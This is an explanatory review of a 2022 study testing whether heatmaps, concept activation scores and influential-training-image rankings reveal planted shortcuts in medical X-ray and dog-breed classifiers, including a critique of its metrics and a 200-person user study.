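# Do explanation methods reveal shortcuts nobody suspects? The 2022 study by Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim

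## Why was it disputed whether explanations can expose shortcuts?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether the usual tools for explaining an image classifier can reveal that it has learned the wrong thing. They give the example of an engineer who trains neural networks to detect knee arthritis in X-rays. Someone hands her a finished model that is about to be used in a hospital, and she doesn't know that it bases its diagnosis on a hospital tag that appears in the images. The question is whether explanation methods, which give some account of how the model arrives at its outputs, would show her that it is defective.

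Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim concluded that explanation methods probably do not reveal shortcuts nobody suspects. The methods could help an engineer confirm a shortcut she already suspected, such as a tag in the image, but they did not reliably reveal one she wasn't looking for. They did especially badly when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The evidence came from models with deliberately planted signals and from a study of 200 people.

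The paper lists Julius Adebayo and Hal Abelson at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), Michael Muelly at Stanford and Been Kim at Google Research. Kim had helped invent two of the methods the paper tests. Adebayo (2021) had already raised the same question in an invited talk at a machine learning workshop, *Detecting model reliance on spurious signals is challenging for post hoc explanation*. Adebayo and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), held online from 25 to 29 April 2022. The version on the preprint server arXiv dates from 9 December 2022.

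### Shortcuts, and why test scores miss them

A spurious signal, which many researchers call a shortcut, is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A hospital tag on a hand X-ray has no bearing on the patient's age, but if the tag appears only on X-rays of young children, a model can identify their age group by detecting the tag. Deciding that a signal is spurious takes knowledge of the field, in this case medicine.

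Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, documented a real case. They trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, and it detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a random fracture image above a random image without a fracture, so guessing gives 0.5.) Another model, trained on the same images, identified the scanner with an AUC of 1.00. Fracture rates differed with the circumstances of the scan, so signs of which scanner took an image were a clue to the diagnosis, unrelated to the bone itself. The fracture model's AUC fell to 0.52 when the researchers tested it on a set in which patients with and without fractures were closely matched on age, sex, symptoms, scanner, order priority and other recorded details.

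Adebayo and colleagues cite this as a model that relied on scanner type. Their claim is slightly stronger than the experiment supports, because Badgeley and colleagues balanced scanner type together with many other variables and so could not isolate its effect. Not all such models behave this way. A hip-fracture model that another team had trained on Australian data kept an AUC of 0.99 in a similar test with fewer variables.

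Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem. Developers usually split their data at random into a training part and a test part, so a clue that works in one works in the other. The AUC stayed at 0.77 on a random sample of the New York test images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout, but does no better than guessing once the shapes move. Shape, position or a count of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would each have solved the original task, so testing on pictures with the same layout can't show which rule the network learned.

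Test accuracy can even be higher for the worse model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. They trained one on the raw posts, where header text and author names reveal the answer, and the other on posts that lacked many of these clues. The classifier trained on raw posts was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

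A different test set can expose a shortcut, but somebody has to decide what should be different about it. When Badgeley and colleagues balanced their hip patients by age and sex alone, the AUC barely changed, to 0.76, so that test on its own would not have revealed a problem. Explanation methods are attractive because they seem to avoid this guesswork. If they show what the model uses, a shortcut ought to turn up whether or not anyone had thought of it.

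### Three kinds of explanation

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour computed after training, without changing the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds.

**Feature attribution** scores each pixel of an image by its relevance to an output, usually for display as a heatmap. The basic version is the input gradient. Write $F_c(x)$ for the score that the model gives to class $c$ on image $x$. The heatmap is then $|\nabla_x F_c(x)|$, which is how steeply the class score changes, up or down, as each pixel changes slightly. Three well-known methods alter this recipe:

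- SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced in *SmoothGrad* (2017), adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients, because raw gradients can jump about between images that look identical to a person.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image, often all black, to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images, so that it can register a feature that matters a lot overall even when a small change to it has no effect.
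- Guided Backprop discards negative values during the backward pass through the network that computes the gradient, with the aim of emphasising whatever raises the score.

The engineer would go through such heatmaps one X-ray at a time and hope to notice the tag lighting up.

**Concept activation** deals in features that a person can name. The method here is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. She collects pictures of striped things (a few dozen can be enough) and a set of random pictures, runs them all through the network, and records the activations, the numbers inside the network, at some layer. Then she trains a simple linear classifier to separate the striped activations from the random ones.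 The concept vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to that classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side. For an image $x$, the sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is

$$S = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations and $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for class $k$. If $S$ is positive, a nudge of the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive. Any pile of pictures yields some vector, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep only the concepts that give consistent scores.

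TCAV requires the user to supply the concept, so our engineer would learn about the hospital tag from it only if she thought to collect pictures with hospital tags.

**Training point ranking** orders the training examples by their influence on the model's loss, its measure of error, for one test input. The direct way to measure influence would be to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, which is far too slow to do for thousands of examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate it without retraining, using a technique from statistics:

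$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t, \hat\theta)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i, \hat\theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the test input, $x_i$ a training example, $\ell$ the loss and $\hat\theta$ the parameters of the trained model. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i, \hat\theta)$ is the direction of parameter change that would increase the loss on the training example. Extra weight on that example moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse gives the shift in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the average training loss curves less. The gradient on the left, $\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t, \hat\theta)$, converts that shift into a change in the loss on the test input. A negative $I$ means that more weight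 on $x_i$ would reduce the loss on $x_t$.

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, which is not true of deep networks. Koh and Liang still found the estimates useful, though Adebayo and colleagues cite later work that found them fragile in deep networks. To discover the knee model's shortcut this way, the engineer would have to choose a tagged X-ray as her test input and notice that the top-ranked training images also had tags.

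### Demonstrations that worked and people who struggled

The best-known example of an explanation exposing a shortcut comes from Ribeiro and colleagues' paper introducing LIME, a feature attribution method that fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single input. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same pictures, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

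That is a large change, but the task was easy. Nearly half the students had guessed that snow mattered before they saw any explanation. The ten pictures included a husky in snow that the model classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow that it classified as a husky, and these two errors nearly reveal the answer. The same students also answered twice, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the pictures again.

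In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) used training point ranking to show that a text model depended on quirks of its dataset.

Adebayo, Muelly and Kim had earlier contributed to the optimistic side. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, which they co-wrote in 2020, tested feature attribution on four kinds of defect: a spurious signal, wrong labels in the training data, accidentally reset weights, and inputs unlike anything in training. To create the spurious signal, they pasted every bird in a birds-versus-dogs dataset onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting model classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

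They then compared the heatmaps from 15 methods with two versions of an ideal answer, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look. The strict version put all the relevance on the background. The relaxed version weighted this background mask by the tested method's heatmap for the background alone. Against the relaxed version, the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the authors concluded that feature attribution can identify this defect. The relaxed version is lenient because it depends partly on the output of the method being tested. Against the strict version, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

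The same paper describes a study in which 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at dog pictures with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. For a sound model, the median ratings were 4 with the input gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For the model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. The heatmaps were of some use, since two of the three medians fell and most participants said the heatmaps had highlighted something unexpected. But some participants still recommended the model, and as a group they rejected it less firmly than the models with other defects, which they recognized mainly by their wrong predictions. That clue is missing when a model has a working shortcut, because its predictions tend to be right.

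*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) could support either side of the dispute. In the NeurIPS conference's published reviews, one reviewer took the main result to be that explanation methods work for spurious correlations, while another called the user results "largely negative". The second reviewer also complained that the authors had not thoroughly discussed what users knew beforehand, for example about the training data.

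Other experiments with people had also produced poor results. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, so that a network could learn from the picture, the caption or both. They then showed heatmaps to 50 online workers and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The workers correctly judged which mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and those who were wrong were about as likely to be very confident as those who were right.

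Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the two bodies of evidence concern different tasks. They argued that the successes often involved a signal that somebody knew or suspected in advance, whereas the methods seemed to perform poorly when the signal was unexpected. Their own 2020 test fits this proposal, because they had chosen the sky and the bamboo themselves and so knew what a correct heatmap should look like. The wolf example fits less well, because nobody had told the students about the snow, although the people who picked the ten photographs knew about it.

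Prior suspicion matters because it determines what an engineer examines. If she suspects the tag, she will pull out X-rays that have one and request the heatmap for the diagnosis that goes with it. Otherwise, she may well spend her time on X-rays with no tag to highlight, and would have to notice something wrong with their heatmaps. The caption experiment suggests that this cannot be the full explanation, because the workers in it knew which two candidates to compare and still did no better than guessing.

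## How did the authors test for a flaw the user does not know about?

To test whether explanations reveal a shortcut that a hypothetical user does not know about, the experimenters must know the shortcut themselves. Adebayo and colleagues therefore created models with known shortcuts by adding an artificial signal to the training images of one class. They checked which models had come to depend on the signal, and compared their explanations with those of models that ignored it.

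### Three tasks and two networks

One task was to judge a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, which radiologists do routinely. The images came from a 2017 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. The training set had 12,282 images, the validation set (used to tune the settings during development) had 1,425, and the test set had 200. The model had to choose one of five classes: infancy/toddler, pre-puberty, early/mid puberty, late puberty or post-puberty.

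In another task, which matches the example of the engineer with the knee model, the network had to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis* lists the grades as 0 (none), 1 (doubtful), 2 (mild), 3 (moderate) and 4 (severe). There were 5,778 images for training, 826 for validation and 1,656 for testing. They came from *Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading Dataset* (Chen, 2018), a public collection drawn from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project on the disease.

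The remaining task was to distinguish ten dog breeds, including beagles, pugs and Saint Bernards. The researchers combined two public collections of pet photographs but do not report how many images they used. They also used this task in their user study.

They used two network architectures. The smaller had five convolutional blocks, which pick out local patterns in an image, followed by layers that combine those patterns into a prediction. The larger was ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. For each condition they trained five models with different random seeds, which set the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. They averaged the results to limit the effect of any one unusual run.

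### The planted signals

The researchers planted three signals: a small "MGH" tag styled like a hospital's label, a pair of vertical stripes, and a Gaussian blur that smooths out fine detail in the image background. For each spurious model, they added one signal to the training images of only one class, which they call the spurious-aligned class, and trained the network as usual. This class was pre-puberty in the hand X-rays and grade 2 in the knee X-rays.

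A network trained on the tagged hands can classify every pre-puberty training image correctly by detecting the tag, without using the bones. The tag is a much more reliable clue than most real shortcuts. In the New York hip X-rays, for instance, the scanner predicted fractures only imperfectly.

Adebayo and colleagues call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur "non-visible". The word is loose, since someone comparing the blurred and original images side by side could presumably see the difference. They seem to mean that blur adds no object for a person to notice. Elsewhere they call it "non-pronounced", and in an appendix they group it with "other visually imperceptible features" that a program that divides images into segments would miss, although it might find a tag.

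Each signal occupies a known part of the image, so the researchers could specify the ideal heatmap, which would place all the relevance on the tag, the stripes or the blurred background. This ideal is less informative for blur, because a heatmap that highlights the background does not show whether the model responds to the blurring or to something else there.

### Checking that a model relies on the signal

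A network may ignore a planted signal, so the researchers tested each model's behaviour directly. They took images without the signal that the model assigned to some other class, added the signal to each, and counted how many switched to the spurious-aligned class. The share that switch is the spurious score. Write $\hat y(x)$ for the class that the model predicts for image $x$, and $x^{c}$ for the same image with signal $c$ added. For a spurious-aligned class $j$, the definition that Adebayo and colleagues give amounts to

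$$\mathrm{score}(c, j) = P\big[\,\hat y(x^{c}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\,\big]$$

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A model sees 1,000 untagged hand X-rays and predicts "pre-puberty" for 200 of them. The researchers exclude those 200 because they can't switch to a class they are already in. They paste the tag onto the other 800, and the model now predicts "pre-puberty" for 720 of them. The score is 720/800, or 0.90.

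A model that scored above 0.85 for any of the three signals counted as spurious, so this one would qualify. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every signal in every class. That is 15 scores for a task with five classes and 30 for the dog task, which has ten.

The score does not rely on any explanation method, so it is useful as an independent check on such methods. Computing it requires knowing the signal in advance, so the knee engineer could not compute it for a tag she had never thought of.

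The models are "normal" only in the sense that, according to the score, they do not rely on the three planted signals. In the conference version of the paper, Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the original datasets may contain other shortcuts, which the score does not test for.

The study leaves out models that score between 0.1 and 0.85. If only 400 of the 800 hands had switched, the model would have scored 0.50 and counted as neither spurious nor normal. The study therefore does not test partial reliance, in which a model uses a shortcut but other evidence often overrides it. Shortcuts that only shift the odds, as the scanner did, could easily produce such models. Their explanations would presumably be harder to read than those of a model whose predictions a tag can flip nine times out of ten, so in this respect the design makes the test easier for the explanation methods.

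### Four comparisons

The researchers could now show either model a normal input or a spurious input, which was a copy of the normal input with the signal added. They defined three measures and a variant, each comparing two explanations. In the table, the "ideal explanation" gives all the relevance to the planted signal.

| Measure | Explanation of | Compared with | What a high value is meant to show |
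|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD (known spurious signal detection) | spurious model, spurious input | the ideal explanation | The method can reveal a signal that the user already knows about |
| CCM (cause for concern) | spurious model, normal input | normal model, normal input | The method is unlikely to alert a user who has only images without the signal |
| FAM (false alarm) | normal model, spurious input | spurious model, spurious input | The method is likely to suggest reliance where there is none |
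| FAM-GT (false alarm against ground truth) | normal model, spurious input | the ideal explanation for the spurious model | The method points to the signal although the model ignores it |

A high K-SSD is good news for an explanation method, and a high value on any of the others is bad news.

K-SSD covers the case where the engineer already suspects the tag. If the method works, the heatmap of a tagged X-ray should highlight the tag and little else.

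CCM is the measure most directly relevant to unknown shortcuts. It models the situation of an engineer who doesn't suspect a shortcut and whose X-rays are all untagged. She could discover the shortcut only by noticing "an issue" with the heatmaps for those X-rays, as Adebayo and colleagues put it in an appendix.

The researchers compare the spurious model's explanation of an X-ray with the normal model's explanation of the same X-ray, which they treat as the standard for a sound model. If the two are almost identical, the engineer has nothing to notice. In practice she can't make this comparison, because she has only one model and no sound version of it. A low CCM therefore means that the explanations differ, but not that she would recognise the difference as a sign of a flaw.

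CCM also covers only one way a user can be unaware of a flaw. An engineer might have tagged X-rays in front of her and not realize that the tag matters. The measures don't cover this case separately, but the user study does, because some participants were not told about possible signals.

The false alarm measures address the opposite danger, that the engineer rejects a sound model. If she gives such a model a tagged X-ray, a method that tends to highlight any sharp-edged object might highlight the tag even if the model doesn't rely on it. FAM detects this indirectly, by measuring how closely the sound model's explanation resembles the defective one's. But the two heatmaps can also resemble each other because both highlight the bones of the hand, which is not a false alarm. FAM-GT is more direct, because it compares the sound model's heatmap with the planted signal itself.

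### How alike are two explanations?

For heatmaps, the researchers used four methods: the input gradient, SmoothGrad (with 50 noisy copies of each image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They say they chose these methods because the four ranked highest on spurious signals in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues. But in that study, Guided Backprop ranked below most of the other 14 methods against both the strict and the relaxed ideal answer.

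The authors used SSIM to compare heatmaps, with identical images scoring 1. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high, leaving the gaps between these bands unlabelled. They justify these bands on the grounds that unrelated images score close to zero. By their estimate, two images of random noise scored less than 0.00023, and two natural images less than 0.005. These figures give a baseline for chance similarity, but they don't establish how alike two heatmaps must be before a person can't tell them apart.

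Concept scores and ranked training images are not pictures, so the researchers turned to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This takes two sets of numbers and, for every possible cut-off, compares the share of each set that lies below it. The test statistic is the largest gap:

$$D = \max_t \, |F_1(t) - F_2(t)|$$

where $F_1(t)$ and $F_2(t)$ are the shares of the first and second set at or below the value $t$. The researchers set the significance level at 0.05. They concluded that two distributions differ only if a gap that large would arise less than 5% of the time between samples from the same distribution.

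The result is a yes or no, whereas SSIM measures the degree of similarity. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that such measures have different units for different types of explanation, so they can't be used to tell whether heatmaps do better or worse than concept-based explanations.

For the hand X-rays, TCAV needed concepts that a doctor would recognise, so the researchers chose six: the three rows of finger joints, the wrist, and the radius and ulna (the two bones of the forearm). *Ossification area localization in pediatric hand radiographs using deep neural networks* lists the same six as the regions that radiologists consider important for bone age. A board-certified radiologist marked the regions, and each concept had 325 example images. The researchers trained the linear classifier for each concept 100 times and tested the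 results for significance. For the dogs, online workers looked at one picture of each breed and answered questions such as whether the dog had floppy ears. The researchers then applied the answers to the whole breed.

To compute CCM, they compared the normal and spurious models using only these ordinary concepts, as an unsuspecting user would. If the test found no difference, they concluded that the concept scores gave the user no warning, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that none exists.

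For K-SSD, the authors added the planted signal to the list of concepts and counted a significant difference as a detection, apparently meaning a difference between the concept rankings of the spurious model and those of the normal one. Under the definition in the table, success instead means similarity to an ideal explanation.

The researchers ranked training images by their estimated influence. Because influence estimates are fragile in deep networks, they made the estimates using a simpler model, a logistic regression trained to reproduce each network's outputs from a compressed record of its internal activations. The outputs of the simpler models and the networks had a correlation of 0.87. On 150 test images, the rankings also agreed fairly well with those from two other ranking methods (rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76). Even so, because the rankings come from the simpler model, they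 describe the network only indirectly.

To compare two models, they took the top-ranked training images for each test image and calculated what share belonged to the test image's true class. Kazuaki Hanawa and colleagues had proposed this measure in 2020, calling it the "identical class metric". For example, if 8 of the top 10 training images for a pre-puberty hand also show pre-puberty hands, the share is 0.8. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two models' shares.

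This share depends on the classes of the listed images and is not affected by their tags. In the contaminated training set, every pre-puberty hand has a tag, so a list full of pre-puberty hands gets the same high score whether the model matched them by their bones or by the letters "MGH".

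## What did the explanations show, and what did people make of them?

### Heatmaps

When Adebayo and colleagues gave a tagged image to a model that relied on the tag, the heatmap matched the tag fairly well. Heatmaps for models that relied on blur matched the blurred background poorly. The table gives average similarity scores (SSIM, where 1 means identical). Each cell shows the range for the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, then in brackets the score for Guided Backprop, which behaved differently.

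| Signal | Measure | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | K-SSD | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.47–0.51 (0.76) | 0.71–0.79 (0.88) |
| Tag | CCM | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.32–0.35 (0.66) | 0.39–0.42 (0.64) |
| Tag | FAM | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) | 0.45–0.47 (0.69) | 0.59–0.68 (0.73) |
| Tag | FAM-GT | 0.46–0.56 (0.61) | 0.41–0.48 (0.63) | 0.73–0.77 (0.81) |
| Blur | K-SSD | 0.19–0.21 (0.13) | 0.13–0.18 (0.31) | 0.29–0.31 (0.35) |
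| Blur | CCM | 0.24–0.29 (0.64) | 0.22–0.27 (0.67) | 0.33–0.38 (0.71) |
| Blur | FAM | 0.47–0.49 (0.51) | 0.33–0.38 (0.58) | 0.47–0.56 (0.73) |

K-SSD, the measure of detection when the user knows the signal, ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. Adebayo and colleagues count this as success and report similar findings for the stripes. Results were weakest for the knee X-rays, where three of the four methods scored around 0.5, at the bottom of the range they call moderate.

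For blur, K-SSD ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. Blur seems to be harder to detect, perhaps because it consists of missing detail. The ideal heatmap covers the whole background, which might be hard to match with scattered bright pixels, but a large area doesn't by itself force a low score. When Adebayo and colleagues used a similar ideal in their 2020 study, the same four methods scored between 0.58 and 0.70 against it.

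The false alarms are more surprising. FAM-GT measures how closely the heatmap of a model that ignores the tag matches the tag, and it ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps seem to highlight the tag whether or not the model uses it.

Some of that similarity may come from blank space. The ideal heatmap is dark except for the tag, and SSIM treats two dark regions as alike, so a mostly dark heatmap could score well without highlighting the tag. The same would be true of K-SSD, however, so comparing the two is informative. For SmoothGrad on knees, the match with the tag was 0.49 when the model relied on it and 0.48 when the model ignored it. For the input gradient on dogs, the match was slightly better when the model ignored the tag, at 0.76 against 0.71. The widest gap was for Integrated Gradients on hands, 0.67 against 0.46. An engineer who sees the tag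 highlighted therefore learns rather little about whether her model depends on it.

Guided Backprop had the highest K-SSD for the tag in all three tasks, but also the highest FAM and FAM-GT. A likely reason is that, as Adebayo and colleagues found in their 2020 study, methods that change the backward pass to add up only positive values give heatmaps that don't depend on the weights in the network's higher layers. Such heatmaps may well highlight a sharp-edged tag in any model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) concluded more generally in *Feature salience* that explanations are driven by how much a feature stands out, rather than by how informative it is. Still, the gap between Guided Backprop's K-SSD and its FAM-GT was the widest of the four methods on knees (0.13) and dogs (0.07), so someone with a sound model for comparison might have learned more from it than from the others.

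Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the networks themselves may be another cause. Harshay Shah and colleagues reported in 2021 that the gradients of networks trained in the usual way do not indicate which features the networks rely on. Networks trained to withstand adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to fool them) did not have this problem. The 2022 study tested only networks trained in the usual way.

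For the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, CCM (the comparison on images without the signal) was between 0.32 and 0.42 on the tag models and between 0.22 and 0.38 on the blur models. For Guided Backprop, it was between 0.64 and 0.75 across both. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the results for the tag and the stripes that heatmaps don't reveal a signal the user doesn't know about. They also point out that FAM was usually higher than CCM, which is true of 21 of the 24 pairs in the table's underlying data. They infer that heatmaps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to alert a user who has only images without the signal.

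One table in the appendix seems to contradict the low detection scores for blur. It covers the hand X-ray models that relied on blur, and lists a measure called "SISM-GT", which the paper does not define:

| Method | "SISM-GT", blur | K-SSD, blur | "SISM-GT", tag | K-SSD, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
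| Guided Backprop | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

"GT" presumably stands for ground truth. The two measures give fairly similar values for the tag, so they may be versions of the same measure. If they are, the two sets of blur figures can't both be right, and Adebayo and colleagues don't explain the difference. In the main text of both the conference version and the later one, they base their conclusion that all the methods struggle with blur on the table with the low scores.

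### Concepts

Concept activation detected visible signals only when the researchers included them in the list of concepts. When the list included the planted signal, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found a significant difference between the spurious and normal models for the tag and the stripes, but not for blur. When the list had only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, the test found no significant difference for any of the three signals.

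This is unsurprising because TCAV tests each concept separately, so the wrist's score for the pre-puberty class can stay the same whether or not the model also responds to the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues read the lack of a significant difference as a sign of "high similarity" between the models, but the test can't establish that. The tutorial *Null hypothesis significance testing* explains that failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true, and that showing two things are the same requires an equivalence test or a Bayesian method. Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose the test compared six concept scores from one model with six from another, and five of the first model's scores but only one of the second's fell below some cut-off. That gap looks big, but one at least as large would arise by chance about 14% of the time, so the test would not count it as significant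 at the 5% level. Adebayo and colleagues don't report how many values they compared, so it is hard to know how large a difference they could have missed.

Adebayo et al. also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps, since their tests indicated that normal models did not rely on the planted signals. That would be an advantage, but the reported result doesn't fit their definition of FAM, under which similar explanations from normal and spurious models are a bad sign. Here they treat the absence of a significant difference as a good sign. They may have tested whether the normal models were sensitive to the signal at all, which would be sensible but would not measure FAM.

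TCAV relies on the user to supply concepts, and an obvious remedy is to find them automatically. ACE, which Amirata Ghorbani, Been Kim and others introduced in 2019, cuts images into segments, groups similar ones and uses the groups as concepts for TCAV. If ACE cut out the hospital tag as a separate segment, nobody would need to think of it beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues ran ACE's segmentation algorithms on images with the planted signals. They found that the algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and judged the segmentation ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

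This check covered only ACE's first step, and it is stronger evidence for blur than for the tag. A blurred background has no outline of its own for the algorithm to find. But ACE later pools segments from many images, a stage the check did not cover, so a tag that it isolates in a quarter of them might still form a group that a user would notice.

### Influential training images

Training point ranking was the only explanation type that responded to all three signals, including blur. When the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it for spurious models than for other models. These rankings came from the simpler stand-in models, so they are only indirect evidence about the networks.

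Even with the right test image, the engineer would have to notice what the top-ranked images have in common. She might notice a tag, but a blurred background would presumably be harder to spot, even if every image in the list had one. When the researchers compared spurious and normal models on images without the signal, they found no significant difference in the share of top-ranked images from the right class.

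That share can mislead, because every pre-puberty training image has a tag. If nine of the top ten images for a tagged pre-puberty hand are also tagged pre-puberty hands, an engineer counting tags has found a problem, but one checking whether the model groups like with like sees a score of 0.9 and is reassured. Adebayo and colleagues found that the class-based measure improved in spurious models, for knees as well as hands, and warn that it could give "illusory confidence".

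A tagged hand from another class would probably reveal more. If the top-ranked images for a tagged toddler's hand were all pre-puberty hands, the mismatch would be easy to notice. But an engineer probably wouldn't look for such an image unless she already suspected the tag.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

These measures describe what is in an explanation, but people might notice more or less than that, so the researchers asked 200 people to assess models that classified dog breeds. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious signals, and the rest formed a blinded group.

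Thirty of the participants were machine learning researchers and 21 were practitioners. Fifty reported major familiarity with the field, 47 limited familiarity and 52 none. About half had trained a model before. The paper sometimes calls the participants practitioners, but only about a quarter had a job like the engineer's in the knee example.

The table gives the median ratings. A dagger marks results where the authors report a statistically significant difference between the explanation's average rating and the control's.

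| Explanation | Blinded, normal model | Blinded, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4† | 3† | 4† | 3 |
| TCAV | 4† | 3† | 3 | 2† |
| Influence | 3† | 3† | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues report that blinded participants did not conclusively reject spurious models with any of the methods, and that informed participants did so only with TCAV. This fairly describes the medians. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would not want its engineer to be neutral about a model that relies on tags instead of knees.

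But the explanations did make blinded participants somewhat less willing to recommend a spurious model. Without an explanation, their median rating for spurious models was 4, the same as for normal ones. With any of the three explanations it was 3, and all three results were significant in the authors' tests. The paper's introduction says that none of the methods was effective when participants had no prior knowledge, which seems too strong.

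Influential training images seem to have made blinded participants warier of models in general rather than of bad models in particular, because these participants gave normal models a 3 as well. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, blinded participants gave normal models a 4 and spurious ones a 3, which is modest evidence that they could tell the two apart. The TCAV result is odd because the researchers had found no significant difference in the ordinary concept scores. The paper doesn't specify which concepts the blinded participants saw. If those concepts included the planted signal, these participants were not fully blinded.

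TCAV's success among informed participants also looks smaller when compared with the blinded group. Informed participants with TCAV had a median rating of 3 for normal models and 2 for spurious ones, while blinded participants had medians of 4 and 3, a gap of the same size. Judging by the medians, the warning made people with TCAV more sceptical of both kinds of model without helping them tell the two apart. SmoothGrad's medians did not change with the warning.

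Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and a shift of one point could reflect a few people changing their minds or many. The control condition is another reason for caution, because informed participants who saw no explanations rated spurious models 4 and normal ones 3, when they should have rated the spurious ones lower. The published medians also combine results for the different planted signals, although the authors say in their introduction that TCAV succeeded only with visible ones.

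### The authors' advice

Adebayo and colleagues give practical guidance only for visible signals, and all of it assumes that the engineer already suspects a particular signal. To use heatmaps, she should choose images that contain the signal and request the heatmap for the class that the signal predicts. For the knee task, that means a tagged X-ray and the heatmap for grade 2. With TCAV, she should define the signal as a concept and test it against the same class. With training point ranking, she should use a test image that contains the signal.

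Adebayo and colleagues present the advice on heatmaps as a way to confirm that a model relies on a signal. Their false alarm results suggest that a highlighted tag is only weak evidence that the model relies on it. An engineer who already suspects the tag could test the model more directly by computing its spurious score for that tag.

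## Does the conclusion follow, and have later tests agreed?

For heatmaps, the claim that unknown shortcuts stay hidden depends mainly on CCM, which measures how similar the heatmaps of spurious and normal models are on images without the signal. A high CCM would support the claim, but on the tag models only Guided Backprop had a fairly high one. The other three methods scored 0.32 to 0.42, roughly "weak" similarity on the paper's own scale, so the spurious and normal models had quite different heatmaps even on images without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues don't explain why they count this as a failure to detect the defect. They may still be right, since the engineer has no normal model to compare hers with, and she couldn't tell from the heatmap alone that her model relies on a hospital tag.

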